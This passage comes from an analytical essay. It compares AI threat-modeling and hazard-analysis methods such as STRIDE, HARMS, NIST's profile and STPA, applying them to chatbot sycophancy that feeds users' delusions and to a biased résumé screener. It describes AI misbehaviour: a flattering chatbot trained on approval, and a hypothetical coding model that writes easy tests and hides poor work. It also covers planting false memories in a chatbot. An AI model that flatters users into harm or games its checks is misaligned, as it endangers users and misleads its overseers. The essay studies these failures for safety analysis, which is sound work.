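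One card relevant to the chatbot covers the risk that users will understand a message differently from how its designers meant it. The recommended steps are to identify different groups of users, involve communication experts and do enough user testing. A team using the card might consider people with psychosis, who may take an encouraging reply as confirmation of a delusion. But Torres may have understood his chatbot correctly, and when a chatbot tells someone that a false theory is brilliant, the problem is usually the message itself rather than how the user understands it.

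Another card, on appealing wrong decisions, recommends letting people contest decisions even if they were never the target of the data collection. That might prompt a team to consider the friend who never gets an apology because a chatbot took the user's side, though the friend would have no way of knowing there was anything to contest.

The same OECD catalog includes a simpler tool that doesn't assume an attacker. OECD's *Responsible innovation toolkit* describes harms modeling, in which product teams consider four kinds of damage: injuries, denial of consequential services, infringement of human rights, and erosion of democratic and social structures. A delusional spiral could count as an injury, and a biased screener as a denial of an important opportunity. These categories are broad enough to cover almost any serious harm, but they give the team little help in identifying specific ones.

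### Malicious people without technical skill

Some frameworks don't assume a skilled intruder but still assume somebody who means harm. *Human HARMS*, by Turk, Talas and Hutchings, presents a model for abuse between people who know each other. HARMS stands for harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance.

The example for HARMS is a smart speaker in a shared home. An abusive partner could set alarms for the middle of the night, delete appointments from a connected calendar, or use automatic routines to change things around the house until the victim doubts their own memory. None of this requires hacking, and the speaker works as intended. HARMS avoids one of STRIDE's main limits because an analyst doesn't need to find a broken security rule.

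HARMS would also be useful for a chatbot with a memory. An abusive partner with access to the victim's account could tell the chatbot to remember that the victim is forgetful and often imagines things. A team using HARMS should think of this attack when it considers manipulation and tampering.

But no partner or other person set out to manipulate Torres, and nobody set out to disfavor the group that does worse with the résumé screener. "Manipulation" describes what the chatbot did to Torres better than any STRIDE category, yet an analyst who follows HARMS as written will look for a malicious person using the chatbot and won't find one. Turk and colleagues don't present HARMS as complete, and they recommend combining it with other methods.

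*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tests coding agents that can affect the physical world, also includes a threat model without a malicious person. One of its three threat models is a "benign-unaware user", who has a legitimate goal but doesn't realize that carrying out the request in the current setting would be dangerous. The agent should notice the danger on the user's behalf. Torres would fit this description reasonably well. But each test case starts from an unsafe outcome specified in advance, such as a fire or an injury. To test a chatbot in the same way, a team would first need to define an unsafe conversation.

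Researchers can discover harms that nobody has specified by talking to the people who might suffer them. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) describes research that does this. The researchers study the setting people live in, the threats they perceive and how they protect themselves, then reflect with them on what works. The threats can be emotional or relational as well as technical, and don't have to come from a standard list.

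This works fairly well for delusional spirals, because people who have recovered can describe how a spiral began and what might have stopped it. But it finds harm only after someone has suffered it, and someone still in a spiral may see the chatbot as an ally. It would do little for the résumé screener, because a rejected applicant might not know whether someone with the same résumé and a different name had got an interview.

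### NIST's profile for generative AI

The most detailed guidance on both kinds of harm comes from the US government. The generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) describes 12 risks and suggests actions for managing them. The guidance is voluntary.

Harmful bias is one of the 12. Another, "Human-AI Configuration", covers people relying too much on a system, treating it as human, or becoming emotionally entangled with it. Its description doesn't mention sycophancy, but emotional entanglement describes well what happened to some of the people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied.

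NIST labels each suggested action with the risks it addresses, and the labels show that it handles the two cases differently. For bias, it recommends comparing performance across groups, using fairness measures such as demographic parity (equal selection rates) and equalized odds (equal error rates). It also suggests field tests, prompts that differ in only one detail, and checking a sample of real traffic by hand. An employer could turn this into an audit plan fairly easily, but would still have to choose between the fairness measures.

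The advice on emotional entanglement is thinner. NIST suggests recording human-like features in the interface, such as pictures of people or mentions of feelings. This could catch a chatbot that presents itself as sentient, but a chatbot without these features can flatter users just as well. NIST also suggests surveying users on how satisfied they are with the system's content. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies more highly, so a team that relied on such a survey could easily make matters worse. NIST's most promising suggestion is to involve users in testing prototypes, including in crisis situations, but it doesn't specify how long the tests should last, and some spirals take weeks.

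NIST also recommends threat modeling, but labels that action as relevant only to information security and to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A team that followed the labels would do no threat modeling for bias or emotional entanglement.

The labels have a similar gap for releases. NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds that a system must meet before anyone approves its deployment. It labels this action for weapons, false content, and dangerous or hateful content, but not for bias or Human-AI Configuration. For Human-AI Configuration, it does suggest sharing test results with the people who can approve a release. OpenAI's managers knew about their testers' doubts in April 2025 and approved the update anyway, so sharing results may not be enough without a threshold.

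NIST also acknowledges that it is hard to decide what counts as harm from bias. Calling something a harm implies a comparison with another situation, and a gap between groups can look different depending on the situation chosen. To avoid this problem, NIST uses examples in which people end up worse off than they would have been without AI. The résumé screener may not meet that standard. If human recruiters had been even more biased, the disfavored group could be better off with the screener, even though it still treats them unfairly.

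NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the general framework that the generative AI volume accompanies, is under revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Bias isn't on that list by name, but it is unclear how much of the fairness advice will remain.

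### How the frameworks compare

| Framework | Does it need an attacker? | Does it name sycophancy or emotional reliance? | Does it name group bias? | Does it give a way to find new cases? | Does it assign someone to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Yes | Only an attacker making answers seem trustworthy | Only harm to vulnerable groups from an attack | For attacks, with playbooks to test them | No |
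| MAESTRO, as Bishop Fox describes it | Usually | No | Only in AI agents that do security work | For agents, layer by layer | No |
| Microsoft, 2019 | No | No, though reward hacking can cover it | No | For attacks, in a companion document | At Microsoft, engineers and incident responders |
| Microsoft, 2026 | No | Overreliance | Yes | Three patterns of accidental misuse, but no test | Shared among engineering, product and design |
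| PLOT4ai, older cards | No | Only deference to automated decisions | Yes | Questions for discussion, and some checks for bias | One card tells the team to identify who decides |
| HARMS | Yes, but without technical skill | No | No | For abuse, with five prompts | No |
| NIST profile | No | Over-reliance and emotional entanglement | Yes | Detailed for bias, thin for reliance | Suggests roles and release approval, but is voluntary |

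A team could get names for most of the harms by combining NIST's profile with a security catalog, but it would still have no good procedure for finding sycophancy. The frameworks with the best-developed search methods use them to look for attackers. Those that don't require an attacker mostly name a harm and rely on the team's imagination to find it. Bias is the exception, because statisticians and economists had already worked out how to measure it. None of these frameworks works backward from an unacceptable outcome to the decisions that could cause it, as the hazard analysis method STPA does.

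### Whether the frameworks work

Researchers have studied how well people do threat modeling for ordinary software. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022), a replication study, cites two industrial case studies, a comparison of two analysis techniques, and a study of the assumptions people make when using STRIDE.

None of the documents on the AI frameworks reports a comparable study, so there is no direct evidence that a team using PLOT4ai or MAESTRO finds more real problems than a team without it. The OECD's catalog has no use cases for either PLOT4ai or harms modeling, although teams may have used them without submitting one. Kumar and colleagues consulted teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners, but they studied how people would use their categories and didn't measure how many failures people found.

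*MITRE ATLAS* (2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. This is one consultancy's experience and concerns only security risks, but it suggests that names have some value even without a procedure, since people without common terms for a problem have trouble discussing it.

A direct experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give several teams the design of a product that later caused harm with no attacker involved, assign each team a different framework, and count how many teams proposed a test that would have caught the problem. They would need a more obscure case than GPT-4o, which most people who work on AI have heard of.

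### The case for extending familiar tools

The best reason to extend security threat modeling is that many teams already do it and it can affect whether a product ships. After the 2019 project, Microsoft changed its development process so that all its engineers building machine learning systems had a threat model to work through before deployment. Incident responders got a standard way to classify vulnerabilities. A separate fairness or well-being review might produce a better analysis, but it would start without that influence over product releases.

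OpenAI's experience supports this argument. Sycophancy was a known concern in April 2025, but the evaluations that could block a launch didn't cover it. Adding it would have required a test and a threshold, but not a new department. Ramokapane and colleagues describe harms to children as security failures for a similar reason. They don't want designers to treat child safety as separate from security.

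Doing both kinds of analysis together can also be more efficient, because the same people can use the same diagram to consider both kinds of problem. For example, an outsider can plant a preference in a chatbot's memory, and a delusion can persist there from one conversation to the next.

The main objection is that a security team may treat every problem as a security problem. Kumar and colleagues found that software developers and lawyers who were shown a machine learning failure frequently thought of it as a traditional attack, such as data theft. A team with the same habit might respond to a biased screener by looking for someone who had poisoned the training data.

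Security teams also tend to use familiar defenses. In its 2026 guidance, Microsoft recommends separating instructions from untrusted content, limiting an agent's access to tools, and requiring human approval for risky actions. These are sensible ways to contain an agent that has misunderstood a request, but they do almost nothing to stop a chatbot from flattering people, which requires no special access.

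Time is a constraint too. At five minutes a card, a team would need more than eight hours to discuss 100 PLOT4ai cards, and it would probably rush the ones that seemed unrelated to security.

These objections are good reasons not to leave the whole job to security engineers, but they don't outweigh the advantage of a process that can stop a release. A team could keep its existing review and add two entries to it. For group bias, a named statistician would run a matched-pair audit. For sycophancy, a tester would ask the chatbot the same question as a believer and as a doubter, and a clinician would read a sample of long conversations. Each entry would need a threshold agreed before the results came in, and the reviewers would have to accept a difference in rates as grounds for blocking a launch, even without a working exploit.

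## Hazard analysis, which starts from losses instead of attackers

Safety engineers routinely reject designs that no attacker could exploit. Their field took shape around the Second World War, when military operators realized that many accidents came from avoidable design flaws (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). Metal corrodes and pilots misread instruments even when nobody wants a crash, so safety engineers could start from the crash and work back to its possible causes without imagining an adversary.

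Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives an example from coastal Washington State. A rental car company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took these cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the device. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device had worked as intended. A threat model of the car would have considered thieves, but it probably would not have considered what the device would do on a ferry.

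### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), one of the oldest methods, dates from the 1940s. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and nuclear power plants. The analyst lists what each part of a system should do, then works out how that part could fail, why, what would happen, and how anyone would notice. Each failure gets three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying them gives a risk priority number of up to 1,000.

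Suppose an analyst writes that the function of ChatGPT's thumbs-up button is to record votes. A button that sometimes drops votes might score 2 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 2 for detection, which multiply to 12. If the analyst writes instead that the button should show which answers help people, it also fails when users vote for an answer that flatters and misleads them. This worse failure might score 8, 7 and 9, which multiply to 504.

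FMEA's detection score suits sycophancy better than the scoring in DREAD, a security method. FMEA gives a problem a higher score if it is hard to detect, because the team may miss it, while DREAD gives it a lower score because attackers may miss it.

But the analyst found the flattery only by describing the button's purpose well. Thomas (2024) warns in *STPA Introduction* that breaking a system into functions doesn't help engineers spot functions that are missing or unsafe as designed. FMEA also examines parts one at a time, so it can miss accidents that happen when every part works. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the movement set off the sensors that detect the ground. This was normal, but the software's requirements didn't mention it, so the software shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface. Similarly, each change in OpenAI's April 2025 update had looked beneficial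 when the company tested it alone.

### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with John Thomas in response to accidents like these. They treat safety as a matter of control and use air traffic as an example. If every airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, they might all try to land at Chicago at 5 p.m., and planes could collide even though no pilot or engine had failed. Air traffic control prevents this by giving instructions and watching what happens. In STPA, a controller can be a person, a program or an organization.

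The analysis has four steps:

1. The analyst names the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss in the worst outside conditions. For a nuclear plant, deaths are a loss and a release of radioactive material is a hazard. The wind that blows it toward a city is an outside condition, because the plant's designers can't control it. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint: the plant must not release radioactive material.
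2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Arrows pointing down are control actions, such as an instruction to a pilot. Arrows pointing up are feedback, such as a radar reading.
3. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which take four forms. A controller may fail to act when action is needed, act when it is harmful, act too early, too late or in the wrong order, or continue for too long or stop too soon.
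4. The analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might do this. The feedback may be missing or misleading, or the controller may have a wrong picture of what it controls, known as its process model. Other scenarios cover safe instructions that nobody follows.

Leveson and Thomas use a case from the University of Graz to show the value of checking the feedback. The brake pedals in a flight simulator there kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real plane dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator didn't show this, so pilots went on braking harder and longer than they needed to. Adding the dip to the software was a better solution than buying stronger pedals or blaming the pilots.

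### STPA on a flattering chatbot

An analyst could apply the same steps to ChatGPT as it was in April 2025. The main loss (L1) is serious harm to a user or someone else from a belief that the chatbot strengthened. A second loss (L2) is useful too, in which a user in real trouble goes without help because the chatbot wrongly doubted them. Without L2, the analyst could prevent L1 with a chatbot that doubts everyone.

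Each loss has a hazard:

- H1: The chatbot keeps adding support to a false belief that the user is growing more sure of.
- H2: The chatbot treats a true and urgent report as false.

"The chatbot agrees with the user" would be a poor choice of hazard. Leveson and Thomas rule out as hazards any states that a system must be in to do its job, such as an aircraft being in flight, and a useful chatbot has to agree with people much of the time.

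The user's health, sleep and friendships are outside conditions, like the wind near the nuclear plant. The analyst has to assume the worst of these conditions, so the analysis includes a user who is already becoming manic. The team therefore doesn't have to decide whether chatbots create delusions or only worsen them, which the clinical evidence can't settle. It can also begin without knowing how many such users there are.

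The control structure has two main controllers, the developer and the model. The developer controls the model by choosing its reward signals, writing its standing instructions, and releasing or withdrawing versions. The developer gets feedback from test scores, thumbs-up votes, usage figures, testers' comments and occasional emails. The model influences the conversation by affirming, questioning, adding information or suggesting outside help. Its feedback is what the user types, plus any saved memories. Users also have some control, since they choose the subject and can stop at any time.

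The table applies the four forms to one action by each controller.

| Form of unsafe action | Developer releases a version | Model affirms a user's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't act when needed | Holds back a less flattering version because users like it less (H1) | Doubts a woman whose former partner really is following her (H2) |
| Acts when it is harmful | Releases a version whose training rewarded flattery (H1) | Affirms a false belief that is escalating (H1) |
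| Acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Releases a version before anyone has tested conversations that last for weeks (H1) | Praises a theory before asking what supports it (H1) |
| Continues too long or stops too soon | Leaves a version in use after warnings about it (H1) | Goes on developing the belief for hundreds of messages (H1) |

The analyst writes the loss scenarios by asking why each of these might happen. The flattering release most likely happened because the developer had a wrong process model, in which users' approval meant that they benefited. The A/B test couldn't correct this because it also measured approval. Better feedback was scarce because users who are hospitalized weeks later don't report it with a thumbs-down.

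The feedback the model receives is misleading in a similar way. Someone in a spiral may sound happier and more certain as they get worse, and a model trained on approval has learned to produce replies that get this reaction. Mehta and colleagues found that a model's own earlier messages also strongly influence what it says next, which adds to the problem.

In another scenario, the model does suggest sleep or a doctor, and the user ignores the advice. Changing the reward signals wouldn't help here. This case needs a safeguard outside the conversation, such as the trusted contact that OpenAI now lets adults name.

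### Constraints that a team can test

Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint, because the team may then overlook better ones. "The chatbot must suggest a break every hour" is too specific for this stage. The scenarios above suggest three broader constraints, each with a test.

The developer must not release a version based on user approval alone. To test whether the release process enforces this rule, someone could submit a deliberately flattering model without telling the reviewers. The process fails if they approve it. OpenAI in effect ran this test by accident in April 2025, when a flattering model got through its release process.

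The evidence the model offers on a factual question must not depend on which side the user has taken, however long the conversation. The believer-and-doubter test can check this if the tester repeats it late in a conversation, say after 300 messages. Testing only the opening replies would miss the problem if 5 of every 10 facts the model gives each user support the theory at first, but after 300 messages the believer gets 9 and the doubter still gets 5.

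If a user starts to act on an escalating false belief, the model must stop adding to the belief and must not start again later in the conversation. Testers could run long simulated conversations and have clinicians mark any reply that adds to it. They should include conversations where an alarming claim is true, so that a model can't pass by doubting everyone. This is the least exact of the three, because clinicians sometimes disagree about what counts as a bad response.

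STRIDE produced none of these because nobody in the conversation had broken a security rule. STPA directs attention to the release decision, the votes that informed it, and the length of the conversation.

The comparison makes STPA look somewhat better than it is, because anyone who knows what happened in April 2025 will look at the thumbs-up votes. The analyst also has to think of a loss before STPA can analyze it. Sycophancy was a known concern at OpenAI, so its staff could probably have named this one. STPA would help less with a kind of harm that nobody has yet imagined.

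### Studies of hazard analysis for AI

Leveson and Thomas offer some evidence that STPA works without hindsight. They report that in many comparisons it found every cause that older methods found, as well as others, and took far fewer resources. In some cases the analysts didn't know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA revealed its cause. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from the method's developers, and the handbook gives no figures for these comparisons.

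The evidence on AI is thinner, and much of it comes from Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues. For a 2022 study, they interviewed 30 people, at six companies, whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They explained each method to the participants for about five minutes, using a car tire as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for ten minutes. The participants thought both methods would bring useful structure to their work, and many liked that STPA begins with people and what they could lose.

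The practitioners were less hopeful about adoption. One product manager thought that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" and change what they reward. Others wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before trying it. These were first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering, so the study shows that the method appeals to practitioners but doesn't show that it finds problems.

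In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then tried both methods on text-to-image systems. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who built, managed or evaluated such systems. They analyzed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with safety filters, and using the product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each stage, or roughly 60 to 72 hours for all six analyses, not counting the interviews and workshops.

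The researchers used FMEA to identify 22 possible failures involving the training data, 12 of them with clear social or ethical consequences, and STPA to identify 22 unsafe control actions. Both methods revealed a problem that the researchers hadn't seen discussed elsewhere. A filter that removes non-English text might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalized groups, and the system might then fail to understand artists from those groups.

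Only STPA revealed problems between teams. For example, the responsible AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them, and no test of the finished model would show that the delay was the cause. The matching totals of 22 don't mean that the methods are equally good, since the lists came from brainstorming and nobody checked how many of the problems were real. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other.

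*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted STPA for AI under the name PHASE. The study used the image generators again and added two medical systems: a Dutch model that predicts sepsis in premature babies and a Canadian project to adjust insulin doses automatically. The lead author discussed the insulin project with two researchers in monthly meetings over eight months. The study produced nine control diagrams. If each took as long as the image generator analyses, the total would be about 90 to 108 hours, again excluding the time spent gathering information.

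The sepsis model shows why it helps to include people in the diagram. Even if an audit found the model accurate and fair, a baby could die because a doctor misread or overtrusted an alert. If the hospital required doctors to follow the alerts, the model would in practice control them. The analysis also found a hazard in the training data, some of which might exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model could learn to recognize the doctor's suspicion instead of the illness, much as ChatGPT's training rewarded approval instead of good advice.

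PHASE also adds a type of loss scenario for systems whose abilities or uses outgrow their safeguards, which fits chatbots well. Eugene Torres first used a chatbot for office tasks and later asked it about the nature of reality. A safety review of an office assistant might not have considered what would happen in that later use.

The guide's running example is COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. The losses it lists include "loss of justice", and one of the hazards is training data that leaves out some racial groups. An analyst who treated the résumé screener the same way would notice a gap in the feedback. The employer sees how the people it hires perform but never learns how the people it rejected would have done, so a biased screener can go uncorrected for years. The diagram wouldn't show which group the screener disfavors or by how much, so the employer would still need a matched-pair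 audit to find out.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published safety argument for an advanced AI system and found possible causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. He notes that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way to identify hazards. A later analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), derives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. That is a sensible goal, but a team must know what the model can do to test whether the safeguards meet it.

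The best figure on the effort and benefit of STPA comes from ordinary software. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. The defects they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if someone had done the analysis at the start, which presumably means that fixing the defects would have prevented the incidents. This judgment was made afterward, but it concerns real incidents, which the AI studies all lack.

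*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) goes furthest in applying the method to ethics. It replaces unsafe control actions with "unethical AI actions" and derives ethical constraints from them. The case study is a system that shortlists job applicants, but the detailed STPA example concerns transparency. One of its losses is missing documentation about the data, and the matching hazard is that nobody obtained the required documentation. The hazard almost repeats the loss, so deriving it reveals very little. A fully documented screener could also still disfavor a group. Zhou and Chen plan to check fairness with questionnaires and statistical measures, but they report no participants, measured results or costs, so readers can't tell whether the process made the shortlisting fairer.

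### Objections and replies

STPA has traditionally dealt with losses that everybody wants to avoid, such as plane crashes. People disagree more about a loss such as "loss of justice". A lender who lists it still has to choose between equal precision and equal error rates across groups. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon reply that requiring a team to list its losses first lets anyone see and challenge what it left out. That is an advantage if people outside the team can read the list.

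The list also doesn't settle conflicts between a company and its users. PHASE gives "loss of user engagement" as an example of a performance-related loss. A chatbot developer could properly list it alongside serious harm to users, and the two would conflict whenever a safer model was less popular. Leveson and Thomas allow teams to rank their losses, so the analysis can record the conflict, but someone at the company still decides the ranking.

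Some disagreements are about whether a product should exist at all. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Hazard analysis could make such software only marginally safer, and it would not address the objection to automating the task. An AI companion whose purpose is constant affirmation raises the same problem.

Another objection is that control structures for AI have no natural boundary. Practitioners in the 2022 interviews wondered how to draw one for ecological harm, or for a general-purpose model with countless uses. Describing human relationships in terms of control can also misrepresent them. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon concede that this vocabulary captures shared decisions and social influence poorly, which is a problem for analyzing delusional spirals because they consist largely of two parties influencing each other.

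STPA already extends well beyond machinery. Thomas's slides for INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, show an aviation control structure that includes manufacturers, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration. The analyst can also limit the analysis to what the designers partly control. For the image generators, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon drew one boundary around producing and sharing a single storyboard instead of around every use of the product. A chatbot team could limit its analysis to personal advice in long conversations. A narrow boundary works well when the most useful findings concern the company's own decisions, as in the example above. It works less well for a harm like the slight drop in satisfaction with friends that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, because many other things affect a person's social life.

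The results also depend heavily on the analyst. In the chatbot example, an analyst who left out L2 might have recommended a model that doubts everyone, and one who drew the boundary around the model alone would have missed the A/B test. STRIDE depends on the analyst too, so this is hardly a reason to prefer it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis separately and compare their lists. But in the studies by Rismani and her colleagues, one lead author did each analysis and others reviewed it, and nobody has reported how closely two independent teams would agree.

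STPA doesn't estimate likelihood either. That makes it easier to start, but a team with 22 unsafe control actions for one stage of development still has to decide which to deal with first. Tracing each action to a ranked loss helps, though many will lead to the same loss. To choose among those, the team needs the counts and rates that STPA leaves out.

### The same diagram for accidents and attacks

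Security engineers have their own version of the method, STPA-Sec. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists a tutorial on it alongside the basic course, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) presents both safety and security as control problems. According to Leveson and Thomas, the analyst draws the control structure and looks for unsafe control actions in the same way for safety, security or privacy. The analyses differ mainly in the losses they start from and the scenarios they end with.

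ChatGPT's thumbs-up votes show how this could save work. A rival could cast fake votes, or users could honestly vote for flattering answers. Both scenarios belong to the same entry in the table, the release of a model whose training rewarded flattery. The company could test its protection against both by giving its reviewers a flattering model without warning them, although the two problems need different repairs.

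Similarly, the unsafe action with a chatbot's memory is the model relying on the entry, whether the entry is a preference planted by an attacker or a delusion the user sincerely believes.

The team still needs to know what attackers can do, or its malicious scenarios will be guesses. STPA-Sec is therefore better suited to replacing STRIDE than to replacing a catalog such as ATLAS, which can supply the attacks for those scenarios.

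## How a taxonomy of alignment failures could be built

Alignment researchers also use the term "threat model", but many of them apply it to any causal story that ends in catastrophe, with or without an attacker. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales uses it to mean a systematic study of how AI might cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent dictatorship. In one well-known threat model, AI systems seek power until people can no longer control them.

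Bales's own threat model has three parts. AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. These harms make each other worse, so together they do far more damage than they would separately. The combined damage is large enough to cause a catastrophe or to be one. For example, a government busy with mass unemployment, in a country where people no longer agree on basic facts, would be less able to respond to AI-assisted cyberattacks. The hackers in this example are adversaries, but nobody has to intend the unemployment. Bales thinks this kind of scenario is plausible enough to be worth studying, though he doesn't argue that it is inevitable. NASA similarly studies ways a mission could fail without predicting that it will.

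Others in AI safety use "threat model" as security engineers do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes threat modeling for misuse as working out who might use an AI system to cause harm, what they want, and which of its capabilities would help them. Two colleagues could therefore agree to write a threat model for sycophancy and produce very different documents. One might explain how a reward signal leads to a delusion, while the other looks for someone who manipulated the reward.

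Bales also argues that the categories in any taxonomy have to be useful. Someone could divide disinformation into what spreads on Monday and what spreads on Tuesday, but the division would be useless. A taxonomy of AI failures could be useful in three ways. It could help a team discover failures in advance. It could help people describe failures consistently, which requires independent coders to put the same case in the same class. It could also suggest a remedy.

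A model that conceals poor work is a useful third case, alongside the delusional spiral and the biased résumé screener, for comparing taxonomies on these tests. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding model that earns a reward whenever its code goes into use. It learns to write mediocre tests that are easy to pass and to take shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly over a similar problem.

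### Classifying by actor and intent

Shah and colleagues divide AI risks into four areas according to who, if anyone, means harm.

| Risk area | What happens | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | Better oversight in training, plus monitoring and access limits in case training fails |
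| Mistakes | A short series of outputs causes harm that the AI didn't know about | Testing, automatic checks on actions, release in stages |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | New norms and institutions |

Shah and colleagues caution that the areas overlap and don't cover every risk. The coding model fits easily under misalignment. More surprisingly, they put sycophancy and statistical bias there too, although a screener doesn't, in any ordinary sense, know that it is being unfair.

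They can do this because they use "know" very broadly. A model counts as misaligned if it causes harm for a reason that lies within the model or its training and that its designers would not endorse. The model doesn't have to be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could in principle detect it in the model's internal activity. By contrast, a model that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral, because the reason the joke is harmful lies outside the model.

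A delusional spiral has causes both inside the model, which tends to agree, and outside it, since the model may have no information about the user's sleepless nights. Harm from missing information would normally count as a mistake, but mistakes involve only a short series of outputs, and a spiral can take weeks. The spiral could also be a structural risk, since Shah and colleagues' examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships. And if a company wants its AI companion to affirm everything, the flattery matches the developer's intent, so it isn't misalignment.

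The screener is only a little easier to classify. In Shah and colleagues' example, part of the model changes its evaluation because of an applicant's protected status, and few designers would endorse that. But some screeners mark down career breaks, and an employer might well endorse that. The unequal effect would then come from a fact about society, that women take more breaks, and the case would no longer clearly be misalignment.

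Shah and colleagues grouped risks into areas by the kind of response they need. The areas point to remedies well for misuse but less well for misalignment, because all three test cases can count as misalignment and they need different remedies. Access limits might contain a dishonest coding agent, but they wouldn't make a chatbot less flattering, and someone has to compare the screener's decisions across groups to find its bias. Shah and colleagues don't report whether independent coders would assign the same failures to the same areas. Their paper concerns only harm severe enough to affect humanity significantly, so they had less reason to distinguish between everyday failures.

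The MIT AI Risk Repository covers a much wider range. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The database began in August 2024 with about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks, according to its December 2025 update. One recently added framework, from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, which is close to DeepMind's division.

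Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by entity (who or what causes it), intent and timing. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. They could classify 1,480 of the risks this way. The AI Incident Database automatically classifies real incidents using an earlier version of the scheme. The table compares the results.

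| | Risks described in frameworks | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity:** AI | 42% | 699 (71%) |
| Human | 38% | 281 (28%) |
| Other or unclear | 21% | 8 (1%) |
| **Intent:** intentional | 35% | 416 (42%) |
| Unintentional | 35% | 560 (57%) |
| Other or unclear | about 30% | 12 (1%) |
| **Timing:** before deployment | 13% | 22 (2%) |
| After deployment | 62% | 958 (97%) |
| Both or unclear | 25% | 8 (1%) |

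The framework figures show which risks people have written about, not which are likely to happen, and a risk that appears in 20 frameworks can count 20 times. Almost none of the real incidents are classified as unclear, unlike the framework risks. This may be because news reports give more detail than a line in a framework, but the automatic classifier may also be assigning a label where a careful person would hesitate.

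Sycophancy is hard to code as intentional or unintentional because the answer depends on which effect and whose goal the coder considers. Users who clicked thumbs-up on a flattering answer presumably wanted a pleasant conversation, not a delusion. OpenAI wanted a better model, but if its managers overruled a warning about sycophancy, as The Decoder reports, they could have expected flattery, though perhaps not psychosis. Nothing suggests that the model had a goal of its own. A coder could therefore call the flattery intentional and the delusion unintentional.

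It is also unclear which entity to blame. Slattery and colleagues' published definition of "other" includes risks that arise from interaction between a person and an AI, which describes a delusional spiral well. But the repository's home page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines "other" only as "some other reason or ambiguous". Someone using that definition would be more likely to blame the AI.

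The screener's bias is clearly unintentional, but a coder could attribute it to the AI that rejected the applicants or to the people who chose its training data. Its timing is also ambiguous, because the bias arose before deployment and did its damage afterward. The coding model's concealment happens after deployment and is the AI's doing, but it is intentional only if the model expected to mislead someone. The model might instead have learned that confident reports earn higher scores.

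Nobody knows how often coders would disagree about such cases. One person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant, and Slattery and colleagues haven't tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. The scheme is still useful for finding overlooked risks. For example, a team that has listed only deliberate attacks can filter the database for unintentional risks.

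### Classifying by where the fault arises

An engineer would probably rather know where a failure came from than whether anyone intended it. It could come from the specification of what the developer wants, from training, from deployment, or from how people use the system.

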